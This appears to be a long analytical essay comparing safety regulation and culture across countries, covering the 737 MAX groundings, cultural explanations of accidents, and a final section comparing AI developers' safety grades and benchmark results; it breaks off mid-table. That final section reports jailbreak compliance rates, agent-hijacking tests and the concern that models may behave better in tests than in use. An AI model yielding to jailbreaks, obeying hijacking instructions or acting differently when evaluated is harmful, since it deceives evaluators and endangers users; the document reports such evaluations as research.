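On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had repeatedly set off MCAS. Nine days later the FAA issued a directive on how pilots should deal with unwanted movements of the tail, but the MAX stayed in service. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

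China acted first, ordering its airlines on 11 March to ground all 96 of their MAX aircraft (Fortune, 2019). Indonesia announced the same day that it would halt flights, and Ethiopian Airlines and Brazil's Gol stopped using theirs. Singapore, Australia, Britain and EASA followed within about a day. The FAA said it saw "no basis" for grounding the aircraft, then reversed itself on 13 March, citing "new evidence" from the crash site (The Regulatory Review, *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019). Longtime US allies had broken with convention by acting before the FAA, which had "defined what's airworthy — and what's not — for decades" (Fortune, 2019).

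The FAA cleared the modified 737 MAX on 18 November 2020. AVweb's *Brazil Clears 737 MAX For Flight* reports that Brazil adopted the American directive a week later. About 20 EASA experts had worked on the aircraft for some 20 months, according to EASA (2020), and the agency made its own flight tests. On 27 January 2021 it instead issued a separate directive, which states that the FAA's "was not adopted" (EASA, 2021). EASA's measures included coloured caps on the circuit breakers of the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, so that pilots could find the right breaker and silence a false warning. China, which had grounded the MAX first, did not approve its return until December 2021.

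### Did recognition spread the mistake, or did independence correct it?

There is a good case that mutual recognition spread the FAA's error. The FAA failed to understand a system on the Boeing 737 MAX, and aircraft with that system were soon carrying passengers on several continents. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agreement with the United States had made Europe progressively less involved in projects the FAA had approved. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that he promised a more independent role in future. Regulators had been accepting more of each other's approvals for years. The 2017 revision of the procedures widened acceptance further, but it can't be to blame, because Aviation Today reported it in October, seven months after the FAA approved the MAX.

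It is unclear whether a second full review would have caught the problem. Boeing's description of MCAS to the FAA was fragmented and partly out of date, and a European engineer reading the same documents might have missed the danger too. Brazil did notice MCAS and demanded training, yet it let the aircraft fly with the faulty design. The joint review found that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule paid too little attention to how changes add up. The FAA and other authorities had harmonised their approach to changed aircraft, so an independent European review in 2016 would also have started from much the same rule. For the same reason, the panel wanted the FAA to revise the rule with the other authorities.

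National regulators' independence worked better after the crashes. If every government had been bound to accept the FAA's judgement, the MAX would have kept flying everywhere until the FAA changed its mind. By the time the FAA acted, much of the world had already grounded the aircraft, which must have made the FAA's position hard to defend. Two nearly new MAX aircraft had crashed shortly after take-off within five months, and regulators outside the United States thought that was enough reason to stop flights until they knew more, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause first. The early groundings did not depend on better engineering. China was in a trade dispute with the United States, so its motives may have been mixed, but Britain and Australia also grounded the aircraft and had no such dispute.

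The later European review is weaker evidence. AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX* reports that the review produced extra requirements and that Boeing, at EASA's insistence, promised to improve the aircraft further. Nobody has shown how much these measures improved safety beyond what the FAA had already required. Brazil reached the same decision as the FAA with far less duplication.

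Regulators can keep the power to ground an aircraft with little effort, and that power saved time when it mattered most. Repeating every design review takes much more work and might not have found the fault in this case. Regulators seem to have reached roughly the same conclusion. The FAA and EASA still have a validation agreement, last amended in June 2025, and small changes still pass between them with little or no review. For new Boeing airliners such as the 777X, however, EASA now examines flight controls and how pilots interact with them much more closely, according to Sofema Aviation Services (2026), a training company.

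## Does national culture itself cause accidents?

Few people blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on American culture, but officials and writers did blame national culture for well-known disasters in the Soviet Union, Japan and South Korea, and some treated it as the root cause. They argued that people who grow up in certain countries are more likely to hide bad news or obey a superior who is making a mistake, and that these habits cause fatal accidents.

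### Chernobyl

In April 1986 an RBMK reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during an electrical test. The Soviet scientist Valery Legasov explained the accident to the IAEA in Vienna that summer, and the agency's expert group based its first report on his account. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Legasov and the expert group both accepted that the RBMK had weaknesses. It had no secondary containment, and its nuclear reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam. But they held that only flagrant violations of the safety rules could have turned these weaknesses into a disaster.

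The group revised this verdict in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). According to the IAEA's summary, new Soviet studies had led the group to shift the emphasis from the operators to the faulty design of the control rods and safety systems. Control rods are supposed to slow a reactor down. But in an RBMK with most of its rods withdrawn, reinserting them could briefly speed up the reaction at the bottom of the core, because their graphite ends displaced water that had been absorbing neutrons.

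The 1992 report also blamed bad culture more widely. *Safety Culture in the News* (rstuartcih, 2019) quotes its best-known sentence, that the accident "flowed from a deficient safety culture" throughout the organisations that designed, ran and regulated Soviet reactors. *Lessons of Chernobyl* (2020) goes furthest, claiming that the accident's root cause was that a culture of professionalism "was largely missing in the Soviet Union", where it was better to fail by the rules than to succeed by breaking them.

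Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the test and went to prison for it, rejected even the revised report. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, he argued that the pumps had worked properly until the power surged, and that the reactor could also have exploded in an accident it was supposed to withstand, such as a burst steam pipe. A rebuttal in Nuclear Engineering International addressed the charge that the operators had disconnected the emergency cooling. That system had no effect on the accident, because its designers had not intended it for such an event and the explosion destroyed it anyway. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in clearing the operators, but the IAEA's group had already revised its view partly in his favour.

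The fault in the RBMK's control rods would have endangered a crew of any nationality. Soviet culture could still be blamed for producing the fault, but several Soviet experts had voiced doubts about the reactor, and the state kept building it to meet its targets. This suggests that institutions mattered more than a national habit of silence. Blaming a "deficient safety culture" is also nearly circular, because the IAEA defines safety culture so broadly that any organisation that handles safety badly has a deficient one. To show that culture caused an accident, someone would need to have measured it beforehand.

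### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made. The commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote in a foreword that the disaster was "Made in Japan" and that its causes lay in "the ingrained conventions of Japanese culture", such as reflexive obedience and a reluctance to question authority. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* observed that the report singled out no organisation as responsible, only Japanese culture.

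The foreword poorly reflects the commission's findings. Ikeda (2012), in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?*, points out that the passage comes from the English version of the report. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later summarised the commission's conclusion as regulatory capture, meaning that regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control. In a later talk reported by JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, Kurokawa again described regulators as "captive" to the plant operators, and also cited a self-righteous mindset and an exclusive, homogeneous organisational culture. These are faults of an industry, and other countries have similar ones, as the FAA's dependence on Boeing's staff suggests.

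A second Japanese plant, Onagawa, makes the cultural explanation harder to defend. It was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but shut down safely, largely because its owner, a different company, had built it on higher ground. Both companies employed Japanese engineers and answered to the same regulator, so neither national culture nor national law explains why one prepared for a bigger wave. Kurokawa's list may still help explain why nobody forced the other company to do the same.

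### Korean Air

Malcolm Gladwell made the most popular case for a cultural explanation in *The Ethnic Theory of Plane Crashes*, a chapter of his 2008 book *Outliers*. Between 1988 and 1998, Korean Air lost 4.79 aircraft per million departures, while United Airlines lost 0.27. Gladwell argued that Korean co-pilots were too deferential. Modern airliners need two pilots who check each other, and a tired captain may miss a danger if the co-pilot only hints at it. His main example is a Korean Air 747 that hit a hill while approaching Guam in 1997. The captain made an error in bad weather and, in Gladwell's telling, the co-pilot did not correct him.

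The best-known critic is a blogger who writes as The Korean (2013). He complained that because crashes are rare, people examine each one so closely that they over-explain it, and that they turn to culture when the crew is foreign. He also went back to the cockpit recording and called Gladwell's quotation of it "severely misleading". Wei's *Asiana Flight 214* reproduces this charge and the full exchange. In a follow-up, The Korean accepted that culture can sometimes explain behaviour, provided the writer knows the culture well and can show how it affected the particular situation. Gladwell replied that he had looked for cultural causes because cultural traits can be changed.

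*Foreign Airline Safety versus U.S. Major Airlines* (Greenspun, 2009) offers a simpler explanation. Co-pilots at many foreign airlines have almost no experience commanding an aircraft. Someone unused to making the final decision may hesitate to challenge a captain, whatever their culture. Gladwell's own chapter supports this with an internal Korean Air report that found low morale and many breaches of procedure, and raised doubts about whether some first officers could land an older 747 if the captain collapsed.

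Deference in the cockpit also occurs outside Asia. *Culture and aviation safety* describes the several years that the psychologist John Lauber spent in airline cockpits for NASA, starting in the late 1970s. He found authoritarian captains who tolerated no interference, and co-pilots who were allowed to fly only occasionally, if at all. The New Republic's *Asiana Crash* mocked the selective use of cultural explanations by asking in its headline why Europeans cause so many train crashes.

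Investigators have nevertheless found deference in particular accidents. In 1990, a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel near New York after its crew failed to make the emergency clear to air traffic controllers. A Flight Safety Foundation article attributes this partly to Colombian norms against questioning authority. It adds that American investigators identified a similar attitude in the 2013 crash of a 777 flown by the South Korean airline Asiana at San Francisco. Salon's *Ask the pilot* (2008), written by an airline pilot, disputed Gladwell's cultural reading of the Colombian crash. The captain did not know exactly what his first officer was telling the controllers, so language may have mattered as much as deference.

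### How researchers score national values

A single accident can't show whether national culture causes accidents, because people can always find something cultural in a transcript afterwards. Researchers therefore compare many countries, usually with scores devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. His power distance score measures how far people accept that power is unequal and defer to those who have it. His uncertainty avoidance score measures how uncomfortable people feel with new or unclear situations, which tends to go with a liking for formal rules.

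Hofstede began with surveys of IBM employees in 30 countries, and he and others have since scored almost 80. He calculated power distance from three questions:

Power distance = 135 − 25a + b − c

Here *a* is the average answer on how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers, from 1 (very often) to 5 (very seldom); *b* is the percentage who describe their boss as autocratic or paternalistic; and *c* is the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them. A country with an average answer of 3, where half the staff have an autocratic or paternalistic boss and 30% want one who consults, scores 135 − 75 + 50 − 30 = 80. The uncertainty avoidance score combines questions on whether an employee may ever break company rules, how long people plan to stay in their jobs, and how often they feel nervous at work. A shortage of jobs or a stressful office could therefore raise it,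 regardless of people's deeper values.

BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* sets out the theory behind the scores. People absorb values early in childhood, mostly without noticing. National cultures differ mainly in these values, while organisations differ mainly in practices. If that is right, an airline can change how its pilots work, even though it can do little about their values.

Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar and Hofstede's most persistent critic, objects that IBM is not typical of any nation and that one company's employees do not represent a country, according to a summary from Tallinn University. His more damaging objection, in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013), is that nationality explains little of the difference in individuals' values. Two researchers who recalculated Hofstede's data found that it explained only 2 to 4%, and Hofstede's own figure is 4.2%. Hofstede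 replies that his scores describe countries, not individuals, and that they correlate with many independent facts about those countries.

In one such check, researchers surveyed 9,400 male airline pilots in 19 countries to see whether their answers followed the same national pattern as those of IBM's staff. They did, and the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.87 for power distance and 0.68 for uncertainty avoidance, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers concluded that national culture affects behaviour in the cockpit even among people who share a profession. But these correlations came from an analysis that was not limited to Hofstede's original questions, which makes a close match easier to find with only 19 countries. His own questions and formulas worked less well. The survey also relied on pilots' answers about work and did not measure how they flew.

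### Air traffic controllers

Two fatal collisions, at Milan in 2001 and over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, exposed problems in Europe's air traffic services. EUROCONTROL, which manages the European network, began measuring the services' safety culture in 2006, according to LSE, the London university that helped run the programme. The programme produced the largest dataset on whether national values and safety culture are correlated.

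*Safety sans Frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) analysed answers from 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers in 17 countries. Staff rated their agreement with statements such as "My manager is committed to safety" or "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers". The table gives average scores, where 5 is the most favourable.

| Region | Managers' commitment, rated by operational staff | Managers' commitment, rated by managers | Incident reporting, rated by operational staff | Colleagues' commitment, rated by operational staff |
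|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.24 | 4.44 | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Western Europe | 3.47 | 3.90 | 3.23 | 3.90 |
| Eastern Europe | 3.71 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| Southern Europe | 2.50 | 4.03 | 2.26 | 3.87 |

Safety culture was weaker in countries with higher Hofstede scores for uncertainty avoidance and power distance. Across the six parts of the survey, the correlations ranged from −0.27 to −0.40 for uncertainty avoidance and from −0.16 to −0.28 for power distance. Both were strongest for incident reporting, which covers whether people feel safe admitting a mistake. In that part, a country's uncertainty avoidance score accounts for about 16% of the variation in people's answers, and its power distance score accounts for about 8%.

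*The relationship between national culture and safety culture* (Noort, Reader and colleagues, 2016) later found the same negative link with uncertainty avoidance in a larger sample of 13,616 staff in 21 countries. *Safety culture and power* (Tear and Reader, 2018) found that managers everywhere rate safety culture more favourably than front-line staff do, and that the gap is wider in countries with high power distance. One would expect the wider gap if staff in those countries keep bad news from their bosses.

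But the effects of national culture and employer are hard to separate in air traffic control, because each country has its own service. Southern European controllers trusted their colleagues almost as much as controllers elsewhere did, but distrusted their managers far more. Deference might explain this, but so might a long pay dispute or a law that punishes controllers for errors. The 2015 study's significance tests also use a sample size of more than 6,400 people, although the national scores have at most 17 different values. None of the three studies accounted for national income.

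Reader and colleagues warn that a low score does not necessarily mean a service is unsafe, since what counts as "good" partly depends on the context. Noort and colleagues propose adjusting the results statistically for uncertainty avoidance, so that services in countries where it is high do not always come out worst. The adjustment would be fair if culture only affects how people fill in questionnaires, but it would mask a real hazard if culture makes controllers hide their mistakes.

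### Plane crashes

Crash records don't depend on opinions. A 1993 Boeing study found more accidents in countries with high power distance, but such countries are also often poor. Enomoto and Geisler (2017), in *Culture and Plane Crashes*, tried to account for this by counting accidents in 68 countries from 1970 to 2012 and estimating how much the number depended on flights, income per person, winter weather and Hofstede's scores, which they tested one at a time.

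Power distance remained statistically significant. A score ten points higher was associated with about five more accidents over the 43 years. In standard deviations, its effect was 0.06, about the same as that of income (0.07) and far below that of flights (0.98). The comparison with flights is less informative, because a country with more flights will have more accidents whatever its culture. Neither weather nor uncertainty avoidance made a significant difference. The effect of uncertainty avoidance was only 0.005, though it was more strongly linked than power distance to safety culture among air traffic controllers.

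The study's method casts doubt on even its modest result for power distance. The model predicts the same five extra accidents for the United States, which had 1,335, and for Surinam, which had seven. The accident count includes military transports and corporate jets, while the flight count covers only airlines. Enomoto and Geisler used income to stand in for airport quality, which they could not measure in most countries. But where they had data, income correlated at only 0.14 with airport investment and 0.05 with maintenance spending, so they controlled for income and weather but hardly at all for infrastructure. They did not publish a version without these controls, so it is unclear how much of the original link came from poverty.

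Their data show how widely accident rates vary among countries with the same score.

| Country | Power distance | Income per person | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 104 | $16,100 | 0.8 |
| Qatar | 80 | $128,200 | 2.8 |
| Tunisia | 80 | $8,000 | 2.9 |
| Egypt | 80 | $8,100 | 17.4 |
| Sudan | 80 | $2,500 | 135.4 |
| South Korea | 60 | $20,800 | 2.6 |
| United States | 40 | $44,800 | 4.5 |
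| Costa Rica | 35 | $9,900 | 25.4 |

These are hand-picked cases, and an overall tendency can hold despite many exceptions. Tunisia's rate is based on only two accidents. But Hofstede rated 11 Arab countries as a group and gave them all a score of 80, so something else must explain the differences in their accident rates. Income explains part of the gap between Qatar and Sudan, but not the gap between Tunisia and Egypt.

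Comparing similar countries is a better way to control for income. Enomoto and Geisler cite a study of military accidents in 14 NATO air forces that also found more accidents where power distance and uncertainty avoidance were higher. The results were similar after allowing for mechanical failures. But Reader and colleagues cite a construction project where Danish workers had four times the rate of lost-time injuries of Swedish workers, even though the two countries are generally considered culturally similar. The researchers attributed the gap partly to safety laws, job stability and training.

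### From countries to cockpits

Even a reliable correlation between countries might not hold for the airlines or pilots within them. Suppose researchers study three airlines in each of three countries. They score how deferential each airline's co-pilots are, from 0 to 100, and count its serious incidents per 100,000 flights.

| Deference / incidents | First airline | Second airline | Third airline | National average |
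|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20 / 4 | 30 / 3 | 40 / 2 | 30 / 3 |
| Country B | 40 / 6 | 50 / 5 | 60 / 4 | 50 / 5 |
| Country C | 60 / 8 | 70 / 7 | 80 / 6 | 70 / 7 |

Within every country, the more deferential airlines have fewer incidents, even though average deference and average incidents rise together perfectly across countries. This could happen if Country C has bad runways, which cause incidents at all its airlines, while deferential crews everywhere follow checklists more closely. A consultant who saw only the national averages would conclude that deference is dangerous and tell the third airline in Country C, the safest there, to copy its less deferential rivals.

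Social scientists call this mistake the ecological fallacy. The crash study is open to it because its data are national totals. The air traffic surveys are partly open to it too. They combined individual answers about safety with national scores for culture, so they can't show that the more deferential controllers in a country are the ones who keep quiet.

McSweeney's figures suggest that nationality reveals little about a person. Suppose it explains 4% of the variation in deference and individual scores follow a bell curve. A random person from a country one standard deviation above the average country will then be more deferential than a random person from a country one standard deviation below it about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if nationality made no difference. Over millions of flights, a tendency that weak could still cause a few crashes. But it is not enough to predict how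 a particular crew will behave, and airlines also select and train their crews.

### Korean Air's reform

National values probably have some influence on whether junior staff challenge their seniors and report their own mistakes. The surveys of controllers and several accident investigations suggest this. In the surveys the influence is small to moderate, and part of it may be due to employers or laws instead. The evidence that national values lead to more accidents is much weaker.

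Korean Air comes closest to testing whether management can overcome such habits. By 1999 its safety record was so bad that President Kim Dae-jung called it "a matter of the whole country". He then moved the presidential flight to Asiana, another Korean airline, so in practice he treated the problem as the company's. In 2000, as Gladwell tells it, Korean Air hired David Greenberg from Delta to run its flight operations. Greenberg tested the crews' English and made it their working language, partly so that co-pilots could avoid Korean's elaborate levels of politeness. He also handed training to a Boeing subsidiary. He kept the Korean pilots, and by the time Gladwell wrote, the airline's safety record had been spotless since 1999.

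South Korea's government also improved its oversight, and Wei notes that the country received the top rating in a 2008 ICAO assessment. With so many changes at once, nobody can say which worked. Gladwell credits the new language and the freedom it gave co-pilots to speak up. If Greenspun is right about inexperience, better training would probably have helped even if they had stayed as polite as before. An airline is also likely to do better after a terrible decade by chance alone, but luck can't easily explain a fall from nearly five losses per million departures to none. The Asiana crash of 2013 suggests that deference had not disappeared from Korean cockpits. Korean Air became much safer within a few years, too quickly for the values its pilots had learned as children to have changed.

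## How far do AI developers differ by country today?

Researchers can compare thousands of pilots across dozens of countries, but only a few companies train frontier AI models, and they do much of their safety testing in private. Any comparison between countries therefore rests on a small sample and on what the companies choose to publish. A good starting point is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades leading developers about twice a year.

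The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from whether a company tests its models for help with biological weapons to whether its employees can safely report concerns. The institute's staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers (six academics and the founder of a youth campaign group) then graded the companies in six domains. They graded against absolute standards rather than against each other, and decided themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the domain grades on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

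| Company | Country | Score | Published a safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States (based in London) | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes | No |
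| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | No | No |

No company did well in the Future of Life Institute's safety grades, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+. The institute concluded that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because the three failing grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. But American companies took the top four places, so a company's home region seems to make some difference.

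### How much of the gap lies between regions?

The five American companies average 1.78, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Mistral, the only European company, scores 0.33. The average for all nine is 1.27, and the squared differences between each company's score and that average add up to 5.72. If each company's score is replaced with its region's average, the total falls to 3.05. About 53% of the variation is therefore between regions, and the rest is between companies in the same region.

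Almost all of that 47% comes from the American companies. Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI, which scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. The Chinese companies' scores are much closer together, with 0.41 points between the highest and lowest.

The 53% figure could be due to chance. An analysis of variance, a standard significance test, shows that nine companies would produce a regional gap at least this large about one time in ten even if region made no difference. Researchers usually rule out chance only when that probability is one in twenty or less.

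Mistral, the only company in its region, also has a large effect on the result. A region with one company has no internal variation, so the calculation treats all of Mistral's low score as a regional difference. Without Mistral, the regional share falls to about 43%. The comparison of Airbus and Boeing had the same problem, with one manufacturer on each continent.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner. Counting it as European cuts the regional share to about 30%. It makes more sense to count it as European if engineers pick up their habits from the people they train and work with, and as American if owners and their lawyers set the rules.

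The Chinese average is also uncertain because it covers only three companies. The index does not grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun, which also train large models in China.

### What the index rewards

The gap between American and Chinese companies varies greatly by domain. The averages below are approximate because they are based on published letter grades converted back into numbers.

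| Domain | American average | Chinese average | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

American and Chinese companies score nearly the same on current harms, the domain that covers how models perform on safety tests, how companies protect users' privacy and how they respond to serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba both received a C-, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. The American lead comes from the other five domains, where grades depend much more on what a company has published.

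Developers differ in how much they publish about risk assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish long accounts of their dangerous-capability evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get the model's help with known weapons, and it used a version without the usual refusals in some of its tests. xAI publishes less, and its document for Grok 4.1 does not assign the model to a risk level. The Future of Life Institute found no results from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral on biological or chemical weapons for their flagship models.

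Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic ran the same test on Opus 4.7 as part of its assessment of cyber risk. Z.ai presented its score as a measure of the model's ability, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment, though the engineers at the two companies may have done very similar work.

An F in this domain therefore means that the reviewers found almost nothing to grade, and the company may still have run tests. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. A wider count by the research firm SemiAnalysis has the same limit. It covered 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and found published safety results for only 31 of them, nine of which had results by launch day. China Economic Review's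 *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) notes that the companies could have run tests privately. It gives no matching count for American developers, and many releases from 2021 or 2022 would look bad by today's standards in any country.

The indicators also favour American companies. They pioneered published safety frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI are the only two of the nine with a public whistleblowing policy. Chinese companies deal more directly with the state. Binding national rules require them to file their algorithms with the authorities, assess security before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The index gives no marks for reports seen only by regulators. The institute tried to correct for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese law, and it suggests that Chinese companies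 may make fewer voluntary pledges partly because their government expects different things of them. Even so, its published recommendations to all three Chinese companies call relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity".

According to the index, all three Chinese companies label AI-generated text, because a national standard requires them to. Of the American companies in the index, only Google DeepMind does.

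But hidden paperwork probably doesn't explain the whole gap in risk assessment. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models, such as help with biological weapons. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) summarises an interview in which the law professor Zhang Linghan made a similar point. She said that Chinese rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave, and that they rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government. A Chinese company could therefore obey every rule without testing for the dangers that the index treats as most serious.

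Four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not answer the survey. Not answering can lower a company's score in two ways, because responding is itself an indicator and the answers supply evidence for other indicators. The effect may be small, though, since Z.ai answered and finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba.

Mistral objects to the whole approach. It told Axios that its models are open-weight, so "enterprises decide how they're fine-tuned and deployed" and can build in the controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). Mistral thinks the index penalises this, and that it is also dangerous for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

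The objection has some merit. One indicator lowers companies' scores for releasing weights that users can strip of safeguards, and a company that expects its customers to add controls might make its models refuse less. But another indicator raises scores for models that customers can run privately. Z.ai also releases the weights of its frontier models, yet its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, while Mistral's model scored 0.40. Releasing weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

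The grades also depend on the reviewers' own views. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Six of the seven work in North America or Britain, one in Beijing, and none in the European Union. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't check whether the Beijing reviewer graded the Chinese companies differently. Reviewers less worried about extinction would probably have given less weight to the existential safety domain. Every Chinese company failed that domain, but so did Meta and xAI.

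### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves depend much less on what companies disclose. The index includes results from several tests that other organisations designed. HELM Safety, from Stanford University, covers violence, fraud, discrimination and similar harms. AIR-Bench uses 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, combines six tests, including whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can turn it against its user. There were no results for Meta's model.

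| Model | Developer | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | CAIS tests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
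| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Alibaba's Qwen has the best HELM Safety score, and Z.ai's GLM has the best AIR-Bench score. On AIR-Bench, the three Chinese models average slightly higher than the four American ones, 0.86 against 0.83. American models do better on the CAIS tests, where lower scores are better, averaging 45 against 57 for the Chinese models. Google's Gemini is an exception, with a worse CAIS result than both Qwen and GLM. Mistral's model ranks last on all three benchmarks.

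HELM Safety and AIR-Bench suggest that Chinese models refuse ordinary harmful requests about as reliably as American ones. Two CAIS tests, on which lower scores are better, show larger gaps. The first measures whether a model refuses hazardous expert questions about viruses. The three Chinese models scored between 98 and 100, while the American models ranged more widely, with Claude Opus 4.7 at 42.3, Grok at 43.9, GPT-5.5 at 84.0 and Gemini at 99.5. The second measures how easily attackers can make a model working as an agent break its instructions. GPT-5.5 scored 41.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.5, compared with 75.8 for GLM and 90.9 for DeepSeek, but Grok, also an American model, scored 90.1.

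The US government has found a similar weakness. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

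These are large differences, but the agency that measured them has an interest in the outcome. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI and quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". This is a reason to look closely at how CAISI sets up its comparisons, but not to reject its figures, since the CAIS tests found differences in the same direction.

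A later Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports mixed results:

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| 31 publicly known ways to hijack an agent | None worked |
| New hijacking attacks, refined by trial and error | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than American closed ones |
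| Ten tasks in writing working exploits for software flaws | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, many more than American ones |

Two Chinese models that CAISI tested less than a year apart performed quite differently against attackers. CAISI used different tests and different American models in 2026, so the two reports don't measure the improvement exactly, but they make it unwise to treat DeepSeek's 94% as typical of Chinese engineering.

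An appendix to the GLM report reveals a bigger problem with the comparison. For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models as the public uses them, with their developers' extra filters, which might, for instance, block a question about a dangerous virus before the model replies. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without filters, as someone hosting a private copy would. Both set-ups are realistic, but the tests compared complete commercial services with bare models. CAISI warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own online service might give different results.

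The American advantage in these tests therefore mixes the effects of nationality and openness. To separate them, testers would have to compare bare models from both countries, or complete services from both. The 2025 evaluation nearly did this, because one of its four American models was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gave only a combined figure for the American models. Openness may matter more than nationality for misuse, because users can strip the safeguards from any country's open-weight models.

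In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' extra filters to measure the models' full ability, so the exercise did not compare safeguards across countries.

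In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. CAISI estimated in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 that the best Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones in ability. Still, Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, and the testers thought a human expert would need about 20 hours to do so. A developer with a weaker model has less need for elaborate tests, which might excuse part of the gap in risk assessment, but Kimi K3's result makes that excuse less convincing.

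In a November report, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. If so, the similar benchmark scores would make Chinese models look better than they are. The same problem would arise with any model, including an American one, that behaves better in tests than in use.

Chinese organisations test models too, and they have less reason to make Chinese developers look bad. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, assessed 15 models for safety and security in coding. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek.

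| CAICT's risk level | Number of models |
|---|---|
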